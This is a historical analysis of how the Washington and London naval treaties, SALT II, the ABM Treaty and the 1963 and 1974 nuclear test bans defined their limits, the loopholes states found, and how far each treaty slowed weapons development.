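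The limit on cruiser size was supposed to save money, but it set the standard price of a cruiser at nearly twice what Britain would have chosen. Britain suffered most because it needed many cruisers. Hansard's *Naval Armaments Conference* records that the naval minister, William Bridgeman, told Parliament before the next naval conference that a 10,000-ton cruiser cost £2.14 million and a 6,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns cost £1.15 million. Seventy of the larger ships would have cost about £150 million, and seventy of the smaller about £80 million. France also found the larger ships too expensive and built only seven of the twenty-one its navy requested, according to an extract on the blog Weapons and Warfare.

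Carriers also benefited from the rules, because the halt on building capital ships did not apply to them and the treaty classed every existing carrier as "experimental", so a navy could replace it at any age. The conversion clause also let navies build carriers on big, fast hulls that they had already partly paid for. The United States used it for the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan for the Akagi and the Kaga. The naval treaties did not limit submarines until 1930.

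Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 restricted its navy more tightly, to six armoured ships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. To replace its old battleships, Germany built the Deutschland class, which had heavier guns than any treaty cruiser and a hull not much bigger. Britain, the United States and Japan could not have built similar ships, because any ship with guns above 8 inches counted as a capital ship and fell under the building halt. France and Italy could begin capital ships from 1927, but a small one would have used up tonnage that they needed for full-sized battleships. The Deutschland type therefore made good sense under the Versailles limits but little sense under the Washington ones. The two sets of ship categories remained different until 1935, when Germany agreed with Britain to follow the Washington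 and London limits in return for a navy 35 percent as large as Britain's.

### The repairs of 1930 and 1936

The signatories tried to close these gaps. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because the Americans wanted few cruisers of the largest size, while the British wanted many small ones. The next attempt, in London in 1930, succeeded, partly because the collapse of the world economy had left every government short of money. The resulting *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on NavWeaps, extended the building halt to the end of 1936, split cruisers into those with guns above 6.1 inches and those without, and set national totals for each kind. A second London treaty, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, followed in 1936 and is also on NavWeaps.

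| Gap | Repair |
|---|---|
| Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count | 1930: a ship built to carry aircraft counts as a carrier whatever its size |
| Submarines had no limits | 1930: 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns, with a few exceptions, and 52,700 tons in total for each of the three largest navies |
| Navies could build any number of 8-inch-gun cruisers | 1930: no more than 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain, 12 for Japan |
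| Navies built 10,000-ton cruisers with 6.1-inch guns instead | 1936: no cruiser above 8,000 tons, and no more 8-inch-gun cruisers, before 1943 |
| A navy could build ships between a cruiser and a battleship | 1936: no ship of more than 10,000 but less than 17,500 tons before 1943, except carriers |
| A ship's details arrived only once building had begun | 1936: four months' notice before building starts, with the ship's speed, guns and machinery |

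The fifth repair, the most interesting for someone drafting a limit, set a minimum size rather than a maximum. It left a gap in size between two classes, so a navy could no longer call a slightly oversized cruiser a small battleship.

But the revisions created new gaps. The 1930 exemption for ships up to 600 tons led to the Tomozuru, and the new cap on cruisers with 8-inch guns led to the Mogami class. The revisions were also slow, taking eight years to close the gap for small carriers and fourteen to lower the limit on cruiser size.

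The 1936 treaty lowered the limit on battleship guns from 16 inches to 14. Britain had proposed this because it doubted that designers could fit 16-inch guns, adequate armour and the speed that navies now wanted into 35,000 tons. The limit would return to 16 inches if any of the five Washington signatories had not agreed to the change by the time the treaty came into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. Japan had already walked out of the conference, so this was likely from the beginning. A navy that wanted to begin a battleship early in 1937 had to choose its guns before it knew which limit would apply, and could end up with weaker guns than the treaty allowed.

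Other clauses let a signatory exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them. The signatory had to notify the others and wait three months. This reasonably protected the countries that stayed in, but it also let a single large outsider undo the limits for everybody. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons.

Japan left the naval treaties for reasons that better drafting could hardly have removed. Its navy had calculated that it needed 70 percent of American strength to win a war in its own waters. In 1922 it accepted 60 percent, in exchange for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new bases in most of the western Pacific. This was a good bargain on paper, since Japan's economy was only 18 percent the size of America's, but many younger officers never accepted it. At the London conference of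 1935–36, Japan demanded equality in cruisers and smaller ships and the abolition of battleships and carriers. When the others refused, its delegation left. The Washington treaty allowed any party to end it for all five by giving two years' notice, and after Japan did so it expired on the last day of 1936. In the doctoral thesis *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, Andrade concludes from these conferences that the deeper the antagonism between countries, the less likely they are to agree on disarmament.

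### Did the treaties slow battleships and speed up carriers?

For battleships, the treaties came close to a stop, the first of the four possible results. The United States and Japan began no new battleship for fifteen years, and Britain began only the two it had reserved. Harris (2025), in *U.S. Navy and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922*, a set of lecture slides, counts thirteen American capital ships that were under construction and were scrapped because of the treaty. Most would otherwise have entered service around 1925 or 1926. The 35,000-ton limit also reversed a trend towards larger ships. Britain's Hood, which the treaty let it keep, already displaced 41,200 tons.

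It is much less certain how long the race would have continued without a treaty. Naval Gazing argues that neither the American nor the British government would have tolerated another arms race, and that fleets would probably not have been much larger without the treaties. That may be true of the 1930s, when money was short everywhere, but it is harder to believe of the early 1920s, because the United States had already spent heavily on the ships it scrapped.

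A private shipyard cannot keep workers who know how to build battleships if nobody orders one for a decade, and Naval Gazing judges that the halt did terrible harm to the British firms. Admiral David Beatty, one of the British delegates, had argued for slower building instead of none. Design work continued during the halt as navies rebuilt old ships and studied new ones. Italy and France began a new generation of fast battleships before it ended, with the Littorio class in 1934 and the Richelieu in 1935. By then, according to Naval Gazing, it was obvious that governments could not extend the halt.

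*Agents of Innovation* (2009), by the historian John Kuehn, studies the General Board, a committee of senior officers that advised on the design of American warships. Kuehn told the U.S. Naval Institute's blog that the navy's advances between the wars, including its successful submarines, happened within the constraints of the Washington treaty and partly because of them. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book in the Naval War College Review, concluded that Kuehn had proved "hands down" that the treaty, which froze battleship building, made the American navy stronger by 1941.

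This is plausible because the treaty took away the ships on which the navy would have spent most of its money, gave it two large hulls for carriers, and left it a further 69,000 tons of carrier allowance to fill. The ban on fortifying Pacific islands also meant that the fleet would have to bring its own air power and supplies across the ocean. Harris sketches an alternative without the treaty, in which the United States finishes its battleships, builds bases on Guam and in the Philippines, and develops carriers as hybrids that are partly gun ships. The sketch is useful for showing what Kuehn's view implies, but it is weak evidence because Harris does not show how he arrived at it, and his slides misdate the conference by a year.

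The main difficulty in judging the treaties' effect on innovation is that several things changed at once. Hone and Mandeles (1987), in *Interwar Innovation in Three Navies*, point out that the American, British and Japanese navies had to absorb new technology while also coping with smaller budgets and arms treaties. Aircraft improved quickly in those years, and no naval treaty limited them. The American navy also ran large exercises that let commanders experiment freely with carriers, and it could have done so without a treaty. Andrade found that American naval strategists adjusted to the treaty limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress, which suggests that lack of money constrained them more than the treaties did.

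Italy's record also gives reason to doubt that allowing carriers while restricting battleships was enough to make a navy build them. Italy had an allowance of 60,000 tons for carriers and could begin no new battleship before 1927, yet it never completed a carrier. The navies that took the opportunity were those that expected to fight across the Pacific and already wanted aircraft at sea.

Pearlman's "hands down" is therefore too strong. The American navy was stronger in 1941 than in 1922, but it might have been just as strong or stronger without the treaty. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the treaty determined which hulls became carriers and how large the early ones were, and probably brought the big carriers forward by several years. The treaty also capped the size and total tonnage of carriers, but this did not hold them back much, because navies in the 1920s were still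 learning how to use the few they had.

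## Defining a new type of missile: SALT II and the ABM Treaty

The naval treaties set a maximum size for each kind of ship and, outside the building halt, let navies build new ones up to it. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, set a rule for land-based missiles that was harder to write, because both countries could modernize the missiles they had but, with one exception, could not introduce new ones. The negotiators therefore had to specify how much an old missile could change before it counted as new. The definition had to be strict enough to keep a government from introducing a new weapon and calling it an upgrade, but loose enough to let engineers replace an ageing rocket motor.

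### The five percent rule

The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the text with the agreed statements that define its terms. Neither side could flight-test or deploy a new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres, except for one new type of light ICBM each. "New" meant different from the ICBMs that had flown by 1 May 1979 in any one of these respects:

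- the number of stages
- the type of fuel, liquid or solid, in any stage
- length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 percent

Throw-weight is the weight of what the missile delivers, including its warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. The table applies the rule to two possible successors to an old missile, using only invented measurements.

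| Feature | Old missile | Permitted range | Missile A | Missile B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and fuel | 3, solid | Same | 3, solid | 3, solid |
| Length (m) | 20.0 | 19.0–21.0 | 20.9 | 20.0 |
| Diameter (m) | 1.80 | 1.71–1.89 | 1.88 | 1.80 |
| Launch weight (tonnes) | 40.0 | 38.0–42.0 | 41.8 | 40.1 |
| Throw-weight (kg) | 1,000 | 950–1,050 | 1,045 | 1,060 |
| Result | | | Old type | New type |

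Missile A is larger than the old missile in every dimension but still counts as the old type. It would count as the old type even with a new guidance system, because the definition does not cover guidance. Missile B is almost a copy of the old missile, but its 60 extra kilograms of throw-weight make it a new type. The throw-weights of A and B differ by only 15 kilograms, about 1.5 percent, so a foreign intelligence service would have to measure very precisely to tell which missile was legal.

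The 5 percent limit was always measured against the missiles of May 1979, so neither country could reach a much larger missile through a series of small steps. But a government could choose which old missile to compare a new one with. The Soviet Union had more to choose from because it had flown three types of ICBM with several warheads, while the United States had flown one.

The rule gave engineers some freedom with the one new missile they were allowed. Its stages and fuel had to match those used in its first launch, but its size and weight were not fixed, again within 5 percent, until the twenty-fifth launch or the last one before deployment, whichever came first.

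### Freezing the number of warheads

SALT II also capped the number of warheads per missile. An existing type of ICBM could carry no more warheads than it had carried in a flight test by May 1979. Submarine missiles had a looser cap of fourteen, the most that either country had tested on any submarine missile. The treaty therefore allowed the Trident C-4 and the SS-N-18, which had each been tested with seven warheads, to carry twice as many.

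| Missile | Country | Most warheads tested | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 7 | 7, but the United States said it would use no more than 3 |
| Poseidon C-3 (submarine) | United States | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (submarine) | United States | 7 | 14 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (submarine) | Soviet Union | 7 | 14 |

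The one new type of ICBM that SALT II allowed each side could carry up to ten warheads. The drafters also anticipated ways around the limits on warhead numbers. A missile with several warheads releases them one after another from a small manoeuvring stage, so a country could have rehearsed fourteen releases while dropping only ten warheads. The treaty therefore counted every release manoeuvre, whether or not a warhead came off. On existing ICBMs with several warheads, it also banned warheads lighter than the lightest already tested on that type, since lighter warheads would have left room for more.

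### The dispute over the SS-25

Carter's government first proposed a ban on all new types of ICBM, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), but the Soviet Union refused. The compromise of one new type each let the United States continue with the MX, a large missile it was already planning. The Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, which carried several warheads, in 1982 and declared it as its one new type. In early 1983 it also began testing the SS-25, a truck-launched missile with a single warhead, which it called a modernized version of the SS-13 from the 1960s.

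The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, a 1985 press report, gives a larger gap, with the SS-13 carrying only half as much as the SS-25. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reports that the Soviet news agency Tass insisted there was no second new type.

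Akhromeyev's answer was arithmetically possible. Suppose the Americans put the SS-13's throw-weight at 100 units and the SS-25's at 150. If the true figures were 120 and 125, the SS-25 was only 4 percent above the SS-13 and therefore legal. Both American estimates would have had to be wrong by about a fifth, in opposite directions. That seems unlikely, but the Soviet Union did not publish its missiles' specifications, so the Americans had no agreed figures to refute him with.

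The negotiators could have avoided this problem by recording the length, diameter and weight of each missile, but they did not record these for any missile, so the 5 percent limit had no agreed starting point. They did write the number of warheads tested on each multiple-warhead type into the agreed statements, and they attached a list of how many launchers each side had.

The definition also did not take into account the SS-25's mobility, which made the missile harder to destroy in an attack. A separate protocol would have banned flight tests from mobile launchers, but only until the end of 1981. By Schelling and Halperin's first standard, making war less likely, a missile that could survive a first strike was arguably safer than the SS-18s in fixed silos, which the treaty let the Soviet Union keep.

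The United States was also working on a second new missile, the Midgetman, which had one warhead. Officials correctly said in 1986 that this did not violate the treaty, because the rule applied only from a missile's first flight test, which was still far off for the Midgetman. Ronald Reagan stopped observing the treaty that year, so the rule never delayed the Midgetman. It did not delay the MX either, since the United States had reserved the one new type it was allowed for that missile.

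### Encrypted flight-test data

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance to the ground. This telemetry helps engineers find out what went wrong, and lets a foreign country that intercepts the signals calculate the missile's throw-weight. The Washington Post describes 40 to 60 channels of data on a typical Soviet test, some of which the Soviet Union had encrypted since the mid-1970s. American negotiators wanted to restrict encryption, but for several years their government forbade them to mention it because this would have revealed what the United States could intercept. A Soviet negotiator eventually raised the subject.

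The resulting clause allowed encryption except where it "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the treaty". American negotiators admitted that deciding when it did so was a judgment call. *SALT Shakers*, an article from the period, explains that both countries wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific rule would have required the United States to disclose its intelligence methods. Enforcement raised the same problem, because a government that complained had to say which measurement it could no longer make, and so reveal which ones it still could.

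Soviet encryption reportedly increased sharply around 1981 and was heaviest on the SS-25, the missile whose weight was in dispute. *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) described a secret American report that found the coding had kept the United States from identifying the characteristics of new and modernized missiles. The Soviet Union maintained that its encryption complied with the clause. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, thought the Soviets had encrypted more once the United States made clear it would not ratify the treaty. He called this a subjective view, but it fits the timing. A better clause would have listed the measurements each side had to send unencrypted, such as those needed to calculate the four quantities in the 5 percent rule.

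### What SALT II slowed

The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments observed its main limits as a matter of policy. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if ratified. Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would no longer follow it. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, he gave Soviet violations as his main reason, and the country exceeded the treaty's limits on 28 November by deploying one more bomber with cruise missiles.

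The new-type rule slowed missile development very little. Earle called it only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted. The treaty would have lasted six and a half years from signature, and a country that needed about ten years to develop a missile would seldom have wanted more than one new type in that time. The rule also covered only land-based missiles. In the same years the United States developed a new submarine missile, the Trident II. SALT II limited its weight and number of warheads but did not forbid it as a new type.

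The largest gap was accuracy. A common rule of thumb for a warhead's power against a hardened target, such as a missile silo, is:

power against a silo ∝ yield^(2/3) ÷ (typical miss distance)²

Halving a warhead's miss distance makes the warhead four times as effective, the same gain as raising its yield eightfold. Engineers could make that improvement without changing the missile's size or weight. Foreign observers would have struggled to verify a limit on accuracy, but a cap on the number of flight tests would have slowed the improvement, which is one argument for current proposals to ban missile flight tests.

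The freeze on warheads worked better than the 5 percent rule. The SS-18 was the heaviest missile on either side and so had the most room for extra warheads, but it seems to have stayed at ten. The evidence is indirect. In his directive, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type and of encrypting its tests, but not of adding warheads, and his government had strong reason to report that violation if it had found it. The freeze was easier to enforce because it set a whole number, the agreed statements recorded that number for each ICBM with several warheads, and exceeding it required a test that the other side had a good chance of seeing.

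### The ABM Treaty's limits on testing

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the development of missile defences according to where a country based them. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each country could test fixed land-based defences at agreed ranges, with no more than fifteen launchers, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The treaty did not restrict research. The United States held that development began when a prototype or working model left the laboratory for field tests, which is roughly when another country could begin to see it.

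The treaty also forbade testing other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, "in an ABM mode", but did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw a Soviet air-defence radar operating during missile-defence tests. The United States raised this in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled questions about compliance, and the Soviet activity stopped soon afterwards. In 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition. The commission had less success with the SS-25, partly because the Soviet Union would have had to give up a missile rather than stop using a radar during tests.

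### The broad and narrow readings

In 1983 Reagan proposed a nationwide defence against missiles, and the resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), relied heavily on weapons and sensors in space. Article V of the ABM Treaty appeared to forbid field-testing them. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced a different interpretation.

Under the traditional or "narrow" reading, Article V applied to every kind of missile defence, including those not yet invented in 1972. Under the "broad" reading, it applied only to the interceptors, launchers and radars of that time, so a country could develop and test newer devices, such as lasers, wherever it liked, but not deploy them. The broad reading relied on Agreed Statement D, in which the parties undertook to discuss limits on future systems that used "other physical principles". Its supporters argued that this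 statement would have been pointless if Article V already covered such systems. Their opponents replied that Article V made no exception for new technology, and that the statement concerned fixed, land-based systems, which Article V did not ban.

Reagan's directive of October 1985, the Federation of American Scientists' *NSDD 192*, called the broader interpretation "fully justified" but left SDI as it was. Congress later refused to pay for tests outside the narrow reading. In January 1987 the Defense Department said that it had to switch to the broad reading immediately to plan four experiments, including interceptors in space and a sensor on an aircraft. Tobey and Steiner, two members of the National Security Council staff, doubted this in their memorandum *SDI Briefing*. Two of the experiments were not due until 1992. Reagan had also ordered quarterly reports on what the narrow reading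 was costing the programme, but none had arrived after more than a year.

If the treaty had been seriously delaying SDI in 1986, the Defense Department would have had an obvious reason to write those reports. The treaty may have been hindering the programme more by 1987. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 261* claims that the restriction was causing growing expense and delay and adding technical uncertainty, but it gives no figures, and its purpose was to prepare Congress and the allies for a change of policy. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* argues that the narrow reading stopped scientists from building on early breakthroughs with realistic tests. Heritage, a conservative think tank, favoured the programme, but the complaint is reasonable because a laboratory cannot reproduce the speed and distance of an interception in space.

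The ABM Treaty affected how the Pentagon designed its tests. One plan, Zenith Star, was to fire a laser from orbit at rockets in flight. The Defense Department argued in 1988 that this would not be testing in an ABM mode, partly because the rockets would accelerate downwards, while a real attacking missile would accelerate upwards. Brent Scowcroft, who became national security adviser the following year, proposed a more useful standard, which was whether the United States would object if the Soviet Union ran the same test.

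### Leaving the treaty

George W. Bush's administration argued that its plans for missile defence conflicted most immediately with the ABM Treaty's limits on testing. On 25 October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had held back several test activities to avoid any suggestion of a violation. Boese reports in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty* that these included using ship-based Aegis radars to track a missile-defence test on 24 October and a satellite launch on 14 November.

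These were small parts of the programme, and their connection to the treaty was in doubt. In an exchange reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2001), a reporter told Rumsfeld that the October test had been delayed for technical reasons and would go ahead in December without the ship's radar. In June the programme's director, General Ronald Kadish, had told a congressional committee that he knew of nothing planned for the coming fiscal year that would violate the treaty, according to a committee member's account for the Arms Control Association. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, argued on the PBS website that development of a national missile defence could continue for many years within the treaty, which set no limit on the number of flight tests of fixed, land-based systems.

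The treaty was a greater obstacle to other kinds of defence. The Heritage Foundation's *How the ABM Treaty Obstructs Missile Defense* lists tests of interceptors on ships and mobile launchers against fast, long-range missiles, and of a laser on an aircraft against a missile that had just taken off. Bush announced the US withdrawal on 13 December 2001, and it took effect in June 2002. *Rumsfeld Says ABM Withdrawal Is Right Move* (Garamone, 2001) reports that Rumsfeld cited the freedom to test as a benefit of withdrawal. On this evidence, the limits on testing steered American work towards fixed land-based defences but did little to slow that work.

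## Choosing which tests to forbid: the partial nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1974

The ABM Treaty restricted tests according to where a country based its defences. The partial nuclear test bans instead limited where countries could explode a device and how large the explosion could be. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 allowed only underground tests, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped those at 150 kilotons. Both treaties followed an attempt to stop testing altogether, which collapsed after three years.

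### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested mostly in the open air. A 15-megaton American test in 1954 exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout, and opposition to testing grew in many countries. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, with talks on a permanent ban to open in Geneva on 31 October.

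*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all held last-minute tests in September and October 1958, before a halt in testing. Partly for that reason, there were more tests in 1958 than in any earlier year. The United States held 77, up from 32 in 1957, and the Soviet Union held 34, up from 16. A government that announces a halt in advance should expect such a rush.

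The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not test in 1959 or 1960, but their commitment weakened. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, Eisenhower ended the formal American moratorium at the end of 1959 and promised only to announce new tests beforehand. The Soviet Union had said it would not test as long as the West did not, and France began testing in February 1960. By mid-1961 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was recommending that the United States prepare to test again, in a *Letter From Secretary of Defense McNamara to the President's Adviser on Disarmament*.

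The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and beginning within two days. The National Academies count 30 atmospheric tests in 60 days, while President John F. Kennedy spoke of more than 40 tests. The largest released 57 or 58 megatons. Kennedy responded with underground tests within two weeks, but American atmospheric tests did not begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests began.

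According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*, the CIA scientist Herbert Scoville thought the Soviet Union had probably been preparing the logistics for new tests since the spring of 1961, and had obviously pursued design work vigorously since 1958. Design work can continue during a halt in testing, so a country that keeps its designers busy can resume testing with several years of untried ideas.

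In a March 1962 address, the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy argued that a free society could not stay ready to test, because good scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen. He was justifying new tests, but the eight-month delay supports his argument. He also conceded that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the USSR superiority, although they had supplied enough data for two or three years of further work.

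After this, American officials judged any proposed ban partly by how quickly they could test again if it collapsed. Kennedy ruled out another indefinite moratorium in January 1963. Later that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, agreed to support the Limited Test Ban Treaty only if the government promised four safeguards:

- a continuing programme of underground tests
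- strong weapons laboratories
- the means to resume atmospheric tests promptly
- better detection of foreign tests

### Why underground tests stayed legal

Eisenhower and Kennedy had both sought a complete ban, but verification was the obstacle. Other countries could easily detect an explosion in the air but could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory.

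In 1958 scientists from both sides had agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships, combined with inspections, could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. The United States then presented new data suggesting that this would be much harder. Burr and Montford explain that Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. The work was so secret that nobody discovered the error for several years, and meanwhile American negotiators used the overestimate to argue for more inspections.

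The United States next proposed exempting underground tests below a seismic magnitude of 4.75. It used magnitude instead of yield because the same yield produces a different signal in different rock. By the spring of 1960 the two sides had agreed on most of this and on a temporary halt to the exempted tests. They still had to settle the length of the halt and the number of inspections when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the planned summit collapsed.

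The number of inspections then became the main point of dispute. In 1961 the United States asked for 12 to 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By early 1963 Kennedy had come down to seven, while the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept two or three. Some participants thought five was the natural compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work and how many automatic seismic stations each country would host, so agreeing on five might not have produced a treaty.

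Eisenhower saw the inspections as a way to detect tests and also to put qualified observers inside a closed society. Khrushchev feared such observers, and later wrote that inspectors would have discovered that his country was in a "relatively weak position".

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed banning tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which he had previously rejected as too little. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in ten days. The treaty prohibited every nuclear explosion in those three environments, whatever its purpose, and any underground explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It had no end date and needed no inspectors. It banned the tests that foreign governments could see and the public feared, whether or not they were the most useful to weapon designers.

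### The move underground

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which reproduces figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives separate totals for underground and other tests. The totals include explosions for peaceful purposes.

| Year | US, above ground or under water | US, underground | Soviet, above ground or under water | Soviet, underground |
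|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

The United States had moved most of its testing underground by 1962. The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before the 1963 treaty and needed several years to build up its programme. From 1964 to 1973 the United States averaged 39 tests a year and the Soviet Union 17, compared with 24 and 10 in the eight years before the moratorium. The two countries conducted about two thirds of all their tests after the treaty.

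The United States and the Soviet Union did much of their work on warheads for multiple-warhead missiles between the 1963 and 1974 treaties. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that both countries had essentially finished developing their highest-yield warheads by the early 1970s, including those for multiple-warhead missiles. The atmospheric tests of 1961 and 1962 had probably laid some of the groundwork. Kennedy had said that a main purpose of the Soviet series was to get more yield from a lighter warhead, and multiple-warhead missiles need the same thing. Even so, the 1963 treaty did not prevent either country from completing the designs.

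### What the 1963 treaty hindered

The treaty's clearest effect was on tests at high altitude. In 1962 the United States exploded a device of about a megaton 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and the test, called Starfish, unexpectedly damaged distant satellites. Missile defence depended on understanding the effects of such explosions, because the defender's own nuclear interceptors or the attacker's warheads might black out the radars that guided the defence. From 1963 the treaty barred both the United States and the Soviet Union from further tests of this kind.

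Laboratories could expose components to X-rays and particle beams, but this did not reproduce the effect of an explosion on the upper atmosphere. The Pentagon also gathered data by monitoring French atmospheric tests in the Pacific. State Department officials objected that this amounted to taking part in the tests, according to the National Security Archive (2013), but Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, let it continue. The United States could still test an interceptor's warhead underground, and in 1971 it tested a device of under five megatons for its Spartan missile.

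The treaty also ended tests of the largest weapons, because no country could safely contain a 58-megaton explosion underground. Even much smaller underground tests in Nevada shook buildings in Las Vegas, and one in the Aleutian Islands in 1971 provoked a public uproar. Ending the largest tests was probably not a great military loss, since Kennedy had noted that Soviet missiles did not appear able to carry such a heavy warhead.

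The treaty also ended Project Orion, an American study of a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions set off behind it. Because the treaty banned all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, the ship could not legally fly, even on a peaceful mission.

### Why 150 kilotons

The timing of the 1974 treaty was political. President Richard Nixon was due in Moscow that summer, SALT II was not ready, and the Watergate scandal gave him another reason to want an agreement. A high limit on underground yields avoided the old dispute over inspections and let the laboratories keep testing.

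The Soviet weapons ministry and the defence ministry first favoured a sliding scale that allowed fewer tests at higher yields. Timerbaev recalls that it would have permitted one or two explosions a year above a megaton, three or four of about 500 kilotons, and so on. The delegation dropped the idea because it would have required strict monitoring, which Moscow was unwilling to accept, and because a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend in public.

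Timerbaev's account of how the leaders chose the final number is second-hand. An American official, William Hyland, told him in 1984 that the US military had wanted 600 kilotons. Kissinger thought this too high and agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, but then had Nixon propose 150 at the summit. Brezhnev accepted, and when Gromyko held out for 200, the Soviet premier told him to sit down. Edward Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation, confirms part of this in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. He writes that the delegation expected a figure between 100 and 200 kilotons and left the choice to the summit. On either account the number was a political compromise, and neither negotiator mentions a particular weapon it was meant to prevent.

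The 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit still ruled out tests that both the United States and the Soviet Union had been conducting. Ifft counts at least 24 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons from 1972 to 1976, the year the limit took effect. Timerbaev counts 18 such tests in the five years from 1969 to 1973. The periods overlap and the sources differ, but the figures are consistent with a rush to finish large tests before the deadline.

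The drafters had to allow for mistakes, since nobody could predict a yield exactly and the laboratories wanted to test as close to the limit as possible. The two governments agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. They also had to deal with the Soviet programme of peaceful explosions, which used the same devices to dig canals and create storage caverns. A companion treaty of 1976 classified explosions by location rather than purpose. Any explosion inside a declared test site counted as a weapon test and any elsewhere as peaceful, with the same limit of 150 kilotons for each device.

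### Testing a large warhead at part yield

A 150-kiloton limit on tests still allowed countries to develop more powerful weapons, because designers can test a thermonuclear warhead at reduced yield. They can fire its fission stage at full strength and replace some of the material in the second stage, which usually releases most of the energy, with material that releases less.

Suppose a hypothetical warhead is designed to release 400 kilotons, 10 from the primary and 390 from the second stage. A test version with the second stage reduced to 130 kilotons would release 140 in total, which the 1974 treaty allowed. If the result matched the calculation, the designers would have more confidence in the full version, even though it had never been tested. The technique was older than the treaty. American analysts judged that the Soviet test of 57 megatons used a reduced version of a 100-megaton bomb.

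Such extrapolation carries some risk, so the limit may have encouraged designers to keep new warheads near 150 kilotons. The Federation of American Scientists, in its page *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, credits the treaty with reducing the explosive force of new warheads. Better guidance made this reduction easier to accept. By the rule of thumb for attacks on missile silos, a 150-kiloton warhead is as effective as a 600-kiloton one if its typical miss distance is about 37 percent shorter.

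A much lower limit would have restricted designers more. In the invented example, a limit of five kilotons would have prevented even a full test of the primary. *Low Threshold Test Ban* (*International Security*, 1987) examined a much lower threshold with a small quota of larger tests to check that existing weapons still worked. Congress was considering a similar plan that allowed a quota of tests up to 15 kilotons.

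### Ratification after sixteen years

The United States did not ratify the 1974 treaty until 1990. President Gerald Ford wanted to avoid a Senate debate during the 1976 election, and Jimmy Carter did not want a minor agreement to endanger SALT II. The United States and the Soviet Union pledged to respect the limit in the meantime.

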